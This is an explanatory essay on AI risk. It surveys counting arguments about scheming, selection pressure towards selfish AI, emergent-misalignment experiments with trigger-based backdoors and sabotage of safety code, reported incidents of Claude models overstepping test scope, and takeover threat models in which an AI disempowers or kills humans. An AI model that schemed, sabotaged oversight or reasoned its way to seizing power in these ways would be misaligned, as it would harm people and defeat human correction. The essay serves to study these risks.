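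*λ* × (expected proxy score) − (KL divergence from the default mixture)

Here *λ* represents optimisation pressure. When *λ* is zero, the agent keeps the default mixture, and as *λ* increases, the agent moves further towards whatever the proxy scores highest.

The theorem shows that for any positive limit on a proxy's information about people's values, however small, some proxy within that limit lets the agent do better than the default at some positive *λ*. The only substantial condition is that some default policies sometimes turn out better than others.

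For example, suppose there are a million default policies. One is disastrous, with a true value of −1 but a proxy score of 10. About half of the others have a true value and a proxy score of 1, and the rest have 0 for both. The agent reweights the policies as a Boltzmann optimiser does, with *λ* as its optimising power.

| Optimisation pressure (*λ*) | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
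| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | −0.98 |

A little optimisation pressure makes good policies more likely while the disastrous policy remains rare. At a *λ* of 2, the agent chooses the disastrous policy about 99% of the time because its score is so high.

The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and level of pressure exist. It gives no method for finding them, and the improvement could be tiny. A misleading proxy could make even a weak agent worse than the default. In the example, doubling *λ* from the value with the best result in the table makes disaster nearly certain, so a developer who didn't know about the disastrous policy could easily set it too high.

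### Would developers keep the limits?

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining an AI's capabilities also limits the value it can produce, and they regard reducing risk without losing that value as an open problem. In Aouad and colleagues' model, a developer with plenty of data could double the gain by allowing four times as much KL divergence. If one company relaxed its limits and got better results, its rivals would have a commercial reason to do the same. Each relaxation might look like an improvement until the search reached a flaw that earlier tests couldn't reveal.

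This pressure applies only while stronger optimisation appears to help. Once further optimisation makes results worse, a limit improves performance, so developers have a business reason to keep it. In the six programming cases where Gui and colleagues found failures, a limit on *n* chosen using part of the data raised the share of correct programs in the rest by about 9 percentage points. Developers have much less incentive to keep a limit that guards against a rare disaster, because it reduces performance every day and its benefit may never appear in a test.

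## Would training produce a typical objective?

Limits on optimisation matter less if developers can train AI systems to have good objectives. Even if nearly all possible objectives are terrible for humans, training might reliably find one of the exceptions. That depends on how training selects among the many objectives that fit what developers can observe.

### The counting argument

Some researchers expect training to produce a bad objective because there are so many more bad ones than good ones.

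1. Developers can observe how a system behaves in training, but not what its objective is.
2. A great many objectives would lead to good behaviour in training.
3. Few of them would still lead to good outcomes once the system had more power or met new situations.
4. So unless training favours those few, the system will probably end up with a bad objective.

The second step covers almost every objective if the system understands that it is in training. A system that wanted only paperclips would then have a reason to behave well until nobody could correct it. Carlsmith calls this *scheming*. In *Scheming AIs*, he sets out a strict counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer, because far more objectives lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour. He has more sympathy for a "hazy" version with a weaker conclusion, that scheming deserves substantial probability, since a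 system could become a schemer in many ways and nobody has explained why training would avoid them all. He admits that this version is "not especially principled".

The fourth step needs an assumption about how likely each objective is. Most lottery tickets lose, so yours probably will too, but that inference works only because every ticket has the same chance. Suppose instead that a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet someone who guesses about 60% can be very confident of being right.

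### Random chords

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox to show how much depends on the weighting. Draw a circle through all three corners of an equilateral triangle, then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If you pick two random points on the circle and join them, the probability is 1/3.
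- If you pick a random point on a line from the centre to the edge, and draw the chord through it at right angles to that line, the probability is 1/2.
- If you pick a random point inside the circle and make it the middle of the chord, the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over something, but "a random chord", like "a random objective", has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to choose it.

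One commenter replied that good objectives will be rare under nearly any weighting, unless somebody builds in a lot of specific information about human values. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces clever animals with legs. So a process can reliably find things that are rare in the space it searches. But legs helped animals survive, and it is less clear that real concern for people helps an AI system do better in training than a good imitation of it.

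The commenter also made up numbers to show how someone who accepts counting arguments might use them. A random neural network capable of superintelligence might have one chance in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ of being friendly. If developers started from a model trained on human text, the chance might rise to 20%, and further training might raise it to 50%. On this view, counting gives a starting estimate, but the final estimate depends almost entirely on the details of training.

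### A parody about arithmetic

Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same kind of reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks almost never generalise, meaning that they do well on examples they never saw in training. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only fits its training examples can do almost anything with new ones. There are therefore "more" networks of the second kind, so by this reasoning training should produce one.

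In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, each with 19,999 possible answers. The number of functions that get all 992 examples right is about 430 million digits long. Almost all of these functions get most other problems wrong, so the network did not learn a typical one.

Networks that fail to generalise exist, and researchers have found some by rewarding networks for doing badly on new examples. These "poisoned" networks got nearly everything right in training but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training somehow did not find any of them, even though they were often close to the networks it did find, one of which scored 98.5%.

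Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that you should give all possibilities equal probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. This rule gives contradictory answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. For example, you could give any event a 50% chance on the grounds that it either happens or doesn't. They conclude that people should give perhaps a 0.1% probability to scheming arising spontaneously. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the counting argument to the creationist argument that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found.

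Evolution found working proteins because organisms without them died. The arithmetic example is more surprising, because a network that had memorised its 992 training examples would have scored just as well on them. So training must have some built-in bias that tends to produce the right answers to new problems. Critics of the parody mostly accept this, but they disagree about what the bias is and whether it also favours good objectives.

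### Replies to the parody

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the parody counts functions when it should count settings of a network's *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the network computes. Many different settings can compute the same function. Suppose a network is a file of 1,000 bits. If the rule for addition takes up 100 bits and the other 900 have no effect, 2⁹⁰⁰ different files add correctly. If a table of the training examples takes up 600 bits, only 400 are left to determine the answers to every other problem, so at most 2⁴⁰⁰ files contain the table. The files that add outnumber them by a factor of at least 2⁵⁰⁰. Counting files therefore predicts that the network will generalise, because a short rule leaves more bits free to vary.

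Belrose and Pope doubted that we can learn much about neural networks by reasoning about idealised programs, and Hubinger agreed that he had no conclusive proof. But if he is right, the parody works only against arguments that count functions. His view also turns the counting argument into an argument about simplicity, because training would usually find the simplest way to do well.

Another reply is that testing a network on new examples exposes memorising but not scheming. A schemer would pass the test, because giving the right answers is the best way to further its objective. The commenter who made this point accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if, for other reasons, AI systems can't or don't scheme. Scheming also takes extra work, since the system has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story.

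Carlsmith replied that the success of neural networks at generalising is weak evidence about which objectives they learn. In Carlsmith's example, a man called Bob lives in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all you know is that Bob ate out on Saturday, it seems reasonable to think he probably had Chinese food. You then learn that he played golf last week, although the town has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. The number of options was a poor guide to Bob's hobbies, but that tells you little about what he eats. Carlsmith agrees that direct evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count, just as learning that Bob loves Mexican food would outweigh the number of Chinese restaurants.

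### Is there an objective to count?

Belrose and Pope also deny that an AI system must have a definite objective behind its behaviour. They discuss an old puzzle about frogs, which snap at flies. In the wild, small black dots are usually flies, so natural selection could not have favoured frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at black dots. The philosopher Jerry Fodor treated this as a serious problem for Darwin's theory. Belrose and Pope think there is no exact fact about what the frog is aiming at. The frog behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet, and they think training an AI needs to achieve no more than that.

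This is less comforting when a system can change its own situation. The two descriptions of the frog predict the same behaviour in a pond but different behaviour in a room full of ball bearings, and a powerful AI might create the kind of situation in which such descriptions differ. Evolution's record is also mixed. Human behaviour once spread human genes very effectively, but South Korea's fertility rate has fallen to about 0.78 children per woman.

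Carlsmith adds that some explanations of behaviour do seem to need goals. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and knows the ticket will let him. If AI systems come to plan in this way, it will make sense to ask which goals they plan for, even if those goals are somewhat vague.

Belrose and Pope argue that even an AI with an explicit internal objective need not scheme. In their example, a hospital's planning system uses a language model to generate many possible plans and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They expect a very thorough search to find a plan that exploits the second network's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate, and think it unlikely to find a plan to blackmail the hospital. This offers some reassurance about scheming, but patients who needed an operation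 could still die.

### What is simple for a network?

If training favours simple solutions, whether this is good or bad for humans depends on which objectives are simple for the network. A system trained to play a video game shows both outcomes. The game's goal was to collect a coin, which was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the system learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. "Go right" was a simpler rule than "get the coin", and the two had never conflicted in training. When researchers moved the coin in a couple of percent of the training games, the system learned to get the coin. Countless strange rules would also have fitted the new games, but they were more complicated than the intended one.

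So simplicity helps if the training data rule out simple but wrong objectives, which is harder when the data contain mistakes. Suppose people rate 10,000 answers and wrongly approve 200 of them. The objective of giving good answers doesn't match those 200 ratings, and recording which ones they are takes about 1,400 bits. The objective of giving answers that people approve of matches every rating, so no list is needed. If training selected only for the shortest complete explanation of the ratings, it would favor the second objective unless that objective took at least 1,400 more bits to describe. This advantage would shrink with fewer mistakes.

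Carlsmith considers the argument that training might favor schemers because their goals can be simpler. A schemer can have almost any final objective, including a very simple one, whereas a system that behaves well for its own sake needs a more specific objective. He finds the argument weak, partly because the extra reasoning that scheming requires seems to him to matter more than a simpler goal, which may save only a few bits in a network that has already learned both concepts.

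Belrose and Pope add that "simple" can mean too many things. If it means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions, then calling schemers simple just means calling them likely. They prefer to look at what real networks tend to learn, such as functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. Carlsmith answers that a schemer is consistent in another sense, because it pursues the same goal before and after it sees the sign. Researchers don't yet know which kind of consistency training favours in systems that can plan.

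### Competition as a reason to expect selfish AI

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave a reason to expect bad objectives that does not depend on how many possible objectives are bad. He argued that natural selection applies wherever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that do well.

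Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that promote their own spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. For example, agents that are harder to switch off will tend to last longer. A company whose agents follow the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than a rival whose agents never break it. Even if some developers build AI systems that care about people, less scrupulous systems may outcompete those.

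A small advantage is enough to make a harmful trait common if selection goes on for long enough. Suppose 1% of agents have the trait, and in each generation companies make 10% more copies of an agent with it than of one without it. After 50 generations, most agents have the trait. AI generations can be very short, so this could happen quickly.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that the comparison with wild animals fails when someone directs the process from above. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs*, Boudry suggests that domestication is a better comparison. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and AI developers can likewise select for helpfulness. Competition between companies may strengthen this selection, because customers want products that do as they ask. Boudry recounts in *What Does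 AI Want?* that three biologists and AI researchers have since warned of "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and criticised the more optimistic view.

The comparison with dogs is a strong answer to the claim that competition *must* produce selfish systems. But breeders can select only for what they notice. Hendrycks points out that an AI system can spread by merely appearing useful, and people would find this harder to detect in a system that knew more than they did. Breeders also select for what they want, and some have bred dogs to fight. So, on this argument, the outcome depends on how well developers can see what they are selecting for, and on whether the systems that sell are also good for everyone else.

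### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Experiments on language models give more direct evidence about what training favours. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or politics. When the researchers asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%.

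One comparison suggests why this happened. The researchers trained another copy of the model on the same flawed code, but this time the user had asked for it for a security class. That model behaved normally, so the code itself didn't cause the change. The first model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would secretly write flawed code, and applied it to everything else. In another version, the model wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. It gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and almost never without it, so a test that left out the trigger would have missed the problem.

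Later studies looked for the mechanism. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to different kinds of character. The pattern for a "toxic persona" had the strongest effect on whether the model misbehaved. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got similar results by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. To make a model give bad medical advice but behave well on every other subject, they had to penalise changes in its other answers. When they removed the penalty, the model drifted back to general misconduct. General misconduct seems to have been easier for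 the model to learn than bad medical advice alone.

The effect also appears in more realistic training. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The broader misconduct fell by 75–90% when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, although the model still cheated. As with the security class, training on the same act led to less misconduct elsewhere when the act no longer implied bad character.

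If good and bad conduct come in clusters like this, training does not pick each detail of an objective separately, which considerably weakens the counting argument. A model that has learned from human writing already has something like a concept of a decent assistant, so training may get many details right just by moving the model towards that concept. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) supports this view. It found that choosing better text for a model's initial training gave the model a better character before later training began, and substantially improved its final scores on tests of misalignment.

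But clusters also let a small flaw in training affect everything at once. The misaligned models resembled villains from human fiction and history more than creatures with incomprehensible goals, and a powerful AI that hates people could be worse than one that is indifferent to them. The models were also inconsistent, and most of their answers were still acceptable, so the experiments show a change in character rather than a stable new objective.

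### Measuring what models prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the values of language models directly. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, presenting every pair in both orders. They looked for a utility function that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility follows a bell curve, and the chance of choosing one outcome over another is the chance that a random draw from the first outcome's curve is higher than a random draw from the second's.

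More capable models gave more coherent answers. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a single utility function fitted their choices better. As models got larger, their preferences also became more alike. If training gave each model an objective at random, there would be no reason to expect this similarity. It probably arises because the models learn from similar text and their developers want similar things.

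Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices between different numbers of lives and estimated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people would endorse these preferences, and no developer had asked for them. But the researchers changed a model's preferences by training it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to questions not in the training data.

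However, a forced choice between two sentences is weak evidence about what a system would do. A model that has no preference still has to pick one, and its choice may reflect a prediction of the answer people expect. If the measurements reflect real values, those values are mostly recognisable human concerns with some odd weights. As with pleasure and novelty, the harm from wrong weights under strong optimisation would depend on whether the model treats the lives as interchangeable.

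### Incidents during testing

By 2026, AI agents had also misbehaved outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though they hadn't tried to hide what they did. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

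The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a higher rate in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, this time with deliberate internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In both sets of tests, the model ran without its usual safeguards against misuse for hacking.

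These models had no evident goal except success at the task they were given. They gave too little weight to the people their actions might affect, which looks more like an objective that leaves something out than one chosen at random. The incidents also fall well short of the kind of misalignment that Thorstad argues AI would need to disempower humanity.

### Is current AI safe because it is aligned or because it is weak?

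Developers now publish estimates of the risk from their own models' objectives. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rates the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions as "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company's rating for misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" by that month.

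Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers it very unlikely that the models it covers have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. It bases this partly on experience with earlier models and on tests of the current ones. Some of the supporting claims are more cautious, such as the claim that the models' particular training was only "somewhat unlikely" to produce hidden misalignment of this kind. The report also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

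METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

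If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capability, it provides little evidence about their objectives. A weak system would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe whether its values were good or terrible. METR's judgement is therefore compatible with both the view that training usually produces good objectives and the view that it usually doesn't.

That judgement may also not hold for long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. The best public models could do tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, and the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

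Better tests of models' objectives would help, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

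## Could an AI harm humans without wanting their resources?

An AI that came out of training with the wrong objective could harm humans even if it had no use for anything they own. It might harm them to stop them from interfering with its plans, as a side effect of industry that makes Earth uninhabitable, or because its objective is about people themselves. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) lists interference and industry as dangers separate from an AI's demand for resources. Yudkowsky and Soares's book also argues that people could shut an AI down or build rivals to it, and that its industrial processes could destroy the biosphere, according to Books That Slay's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies Summary and Analysis*.

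### Humans as a threat

In an example from MIRI, an AI's only goal is to move a ball up a hill. People who get in its way are obstacles, just as a wall would be. So are people who try to switch it off or give it a different goal, because either would make the ball less likely to reach the top. This is true even if the AI has no survival instinct and no interest in the land around the hill.

The general argument runs as follows.

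1. A very capable AI has an objective that people would oppose if they understood it.
2. While people have power, they might switch the AI off, change its objective or build a rival AI with different aims.
3. Any of these would make the AI less likely to achieve its objective.
4. The AI can prevent them by taking power away from people, and this would cost it less than the interference probably would.
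5. So it has reason to take that power, even if it already has all the resources it needs.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares stresses that humans could build a rival superintelligence. Humanity alone might be no match for the first one, but the rival could be. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building it.

The fourth step holds only for AIs within a certain range of power. Suppose an AI scores 1 if it achieves its objective and 0 if it doesn't, and people have a 5% chance of stopping it if it leaves them in charge. If an attack on humanity had a 60% chance of success, the AI would do better not to attack, at least until it grew strong enough to raise that chance to, say, 99%. But if people had only a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it, an attack would gain it almost nothing.

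Rival countries often keep the peace because each fears the damage the other could do. According to the responses to critics of *AI Survival Stories*, deterrence requires opponents of roughly comparable power, and humanity might be unable to deter a superintelligent AI.

The argument also gives an AI a reason to disempower people, but it could do that without killing them. Another contributor to the debate on Soares's post argued that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that this would not take many resources compared with feeding that human. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research accepts that a takeover might kill most people, but thinks it might also kill almost nobody. Human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and killing people early could provoke a stronger response while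 the AI was still quietly building up power. Critics replied that coup leaders spare people because they want subjects to rule or foreign customers to trade with, and an AI might want neither. One suggested that once an AI had enough robots to maintain itself, releasing an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

People might also die because AIs threaten one another. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who called the gain from harvesting the biosphere a rounding error, thinks this is the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Expanding a couple of days faster hardly matters to AIs as a group, but it could win one of them a much larger share of all resources. So an AI at war might seize what people need, even if it would have spared them in peacetime.

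### Humans as bystanders

Soares said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if AIs care nothing for people and use the world for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". MIRI compares humanity to crabgrass on a construction site, because the builders have nothing against the grass but don't plan around it.

Humans can survive only within a narrow range of temperatures, and they need breathable air and drinkable water. Industry on a large enough scale changes the temperature, air and water, and an AI that gave no weight to human welfare would have no reason to stop before conditions became deadly. MIRI thinks rapidly multiplying machinery could make Earth uninhabitable within a few months, partly through waste heat.

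A rough calculation shows how much industry this would take. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts of power, roughly 1/6,000 of what Earth absorbs from sunlight. If industry released a tenth as much heat as Earth absorbs from sunlight, the average surface temperature would rise by about 7°C. If it released as much heat as Earth absorbs, the rise would be more than 50°C, and hardly anyone could survive outdoors. Energy use would have to double about 13 times to reach that point, which would take three months at one doubling a week.

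Soares also imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, leaving Earth to freeze. This is closer to the resource-competition argument, because the AI takes sunlight that people need to survive. Waste heat, by contrast, could kill people even if the AI took nothing from them. Christiano considers pollution from rapid industrialisation more important and more plausible than the collectors.

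The side-effect argument is weakest in assuming that an AI would want to build an enormous amount of industry, quickly and on Earth. An AI with modest aims might never build enough to threaten human survival, and one with vast aims could slow down or build elsewhere. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and estimates that it would lose AIs well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. But an AI that was completely indifferent to people would not accept even that loss to keep them alive.

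### The substrate-needs argument

A more radical version of the argument applies even to an AI that wants people to live. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, evolutionary pressure would gradually change any self-sufficient system of machines until it expanded enough to make Earth uninhabitable for biological life.

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Remmelt Ellen starts from the fact that machines wear out. An AI that maintains itself has to make replacement parts and run the mines and factories that supply them. As in Hendrycks's argument, natural selection then plays a role, here favouring parts and programs whose effects on their surroundings help to produce more of the same kind. Hardware and human bodies need very different conditions. Making silicon chips, for example, requires temperatures above 1,400°C. Since the AI can't detect and correct every effect of its parts, the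 environment drifts towards what the hardware needs. Ellen cites an estimate that this would cause extinction across whole ecosystems in less than 500 years.

A critic of the essay replied that deliberate engineering already works much faster than selection. The critic suggested that copies of an AI could keep checking one another for corruption, or do most of their manufacturing on uninhabited planets. As a last resort, an AI that cared about people could shut itself down long before the 500 years were up. Ellen answered that finding a corrupted bit is far easier than finding harmful interactions across an industry, and that no check can detect every fault, so undetected ones can spread. A commenter on *What if alignment is not enough* thought the argument might work over infinite time, but seems to assume "an incompetent superintelligence" on any timescale that matters.

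Ellen is too quick to conclude that because an AI can't control every effect of its actions, it can't control the lethal ones. Chip factories already melt silicon while people live safely nearby. A change big enough to kill everyone should also be easier to notice than most, because people would start falling ill.

### Objectives that are about people

An AI whose objective concerns people might have a reason to keep them in a particular condition, unlike an indifferent AI. A random objective would probably have nothing to do with humans, but trained systems are more likely to have objectives that do, because they learn from human writing and developers reward them for how they deal with people. The danger is that such an AI will want people to exist in a condition they would reject.

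One critic of Greenblatt's essay gave the example of an AI that wants Earth to provide plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant, and so might replace people with creatures that always need help. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* imagines an AI that cares slightly about "free people getting what they want" and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. The AI might grant every wish, including one for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals. Or it might edit people to suit its other preferences, as a conservationist might edit mosquitoes to stop them killing children.

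Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They show that caring about people a little can go wrong in many ways, but not how likely it is to go wrong. Current language models could easily explain why almost nobody who asks for freedom wants a paradise for worms. The important question is whether an AI would act on that understanding, as in the dispute over Barnett's argument.

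### Near misses that cause suffering

Some writers worry less about extinction than about futures full of misery. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), Sotala and Gloor define *suffering risks* as those in which a bad outcome would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale. On this view, an AI that nearly shared human values could cause a worse outcome than one that made only paperclips, because it might fill the universe with minds, and a mistake about what was good for them could affect them all.

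Brian Tomasik argues on his website, Reducing Suffering, that some near misses in AI alignment could cause astronomical amounts of suffering. Promoting your values more successfully can then make the future worse by those same values. He discusses a version of the Laffer curve, the economic idea that raising taxes can first increase revenue and then reduce it. As alignment research improves, expected suffering might rise at first and fall only once the research is good enough.

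To illustrate how this could happen, suppose a universe without minds is worth 0, a wonderful future 1 and a near miss −1.

| Alignment effort | Unrelated objective | Near miss | Success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Some | 60% | 30% | 10% | −0.2 |
| Thorough | 10% | 10% | 80% | 0.7 |

Some effort is worse than none in this example because it produces more near misses than successes. But if nine near misses in ten were worth 0.5 and only the tenth was worth −1, some effort would have an expected value of about 0.2 and would no longer be worse than none. The result also depends on how much weight someone gives to suffering. If the terrible near misses counted as −100, even thorough effort would be slightly worse than none.

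The argument depends on how often a near miss leads to suffering, and nobody has a good estimate of that. The argument also gives developers a reason to try to avoid the worst outcomes as well as aim for the best one. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) suggests that avoiding the worst outcomes may be easier, since it requires less precision than achieving one very specific outcome. People with quite different values could also support this goal.

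### A reversed sign

If someone reverses the sign of an objective that measures human welfare, an AI pursuing it will look for the outcome that people would find worst. The more accurately the original objective captured what people care about, the worse the result would be. An AI that ignored people would have no reason to look for such an outcome.

OpenAI researchers once made this mistake. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which reports an early experiment in training language models on human ratings. A change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model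 soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

The mistake did no lasting harm, and a complete reversal is one of the easier errors to catch because almost everything the system does is wrong. A reversed sign in one small part of an objective, or a reversed objective in a system that was hiding its aims, would be harder to spot. But the incident shows that one ordinary bug can make a system aim for the things it has learned people dislike.

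Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to want people dead or drastically altered. Even if training gave a system some strange preference about people, he expects that on reflection it would probably come to care about something less specific than the humans now alive. He guesses that if AIs took over, there would be about an 8% chance that such motives would lead them to kill many people.

### The price of sparing humanity

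The threat and side-effect arguments both assume that an AI lacks a strong enough reason to spare people. If it would give up as little by sparing them as Christiano and Greenblatt estimate, a very weak reason could be enough.

Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. People spend far more on things like preserving landscapes and honouring gods they don't believe in. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and thinks it could easily end up caring slightly about the civilisation that created it. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care at all.

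Soares replied that his post was about an AI that is *utterly* indifferent. He thinks getting a very capable AI to care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the actual humans.

The resources needed also depend on what an AI would be preserving. Greenblatt estimates that leaving Earth in good condition would take less than a billionth of all resources. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take less, and scanning their brains and running them as software would take less still, which might be about a trillionth. So an AI with only a very weak motive to keep people alive might choose a form of survival that many people would not recognise as survival. Greenblatt counts scanning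 people without their consent as killing them, unless they would be fine with it on reflection. One of his critics thought most people might prefer the scan once they understood the situation.

### How slight can the concern be?

Greenblatt's critics objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. If peaches are worth $5 to you and apples are worth 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches rather than setting aside 1% for apples.

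The size of the universe makes this objection serious. If AIs could reach about 20 billion galaxies and had to give up a billionth of them to spare humans, they would lose 20 galaxies. Suppose an AI assigns a value of 1 to having the whole reachable universe for its own projects, plus a bonus if humans survive. If the bonus is one millionth, it is 1,000 times the loss from sparing humans, so the AI spares them. If the bonus is worth as much as one galaxy, it is only a twentieth of the loss, so the AI lets them die. Someone could reasonably describe the AI as caring slightly about humans in both cases.

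Greenblatt answered that by slight concern he means being willing to give up a tiny fraction of one's resources, however large that fraction is in absolute terms. He thinks people often care in this way, and suggests that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. A critic replied that humans are simply bad at responding to very large numbers, and that a much more capable mind would be unlikely to share this limitation.

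They also disagreed about how naturally an AI would come to respect the wishes of beings that already exist. One critic thought this target was so narrow that if an AI had a decent chance of hitting it, the alignment problem would be 90% solved. Greenblatt pointed out that humans give some weight to other beings' wishes even though the target is narrow. His critic thought this generalised from a single example, since minds that developed under different conditions might want different things. Language models learn from human writing, so they are not a completely separate case, but nobody knows whether this respect would survive in far more capable systems.

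An AI that cared about people might still fail to save them. An impatient AI might consider a month's delay to save them a major loss, and AIs racing one another might be unable to agree to slow down. Greenblatt adds that people and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities. An AI with only a slight preference for sparing humans might likewise harm them.

### Could people offer an AI something in return?

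An AI that did not care about people might still keep them alive if it gained from trading with them. Economists argue that even a very productive country can gain by trading with one that is worse at everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024).

| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
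| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

If each country makes 30 hotdogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If instead Freedonia makes all 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes the other 45 hotdogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hotdogs, each country ends up with the same food, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

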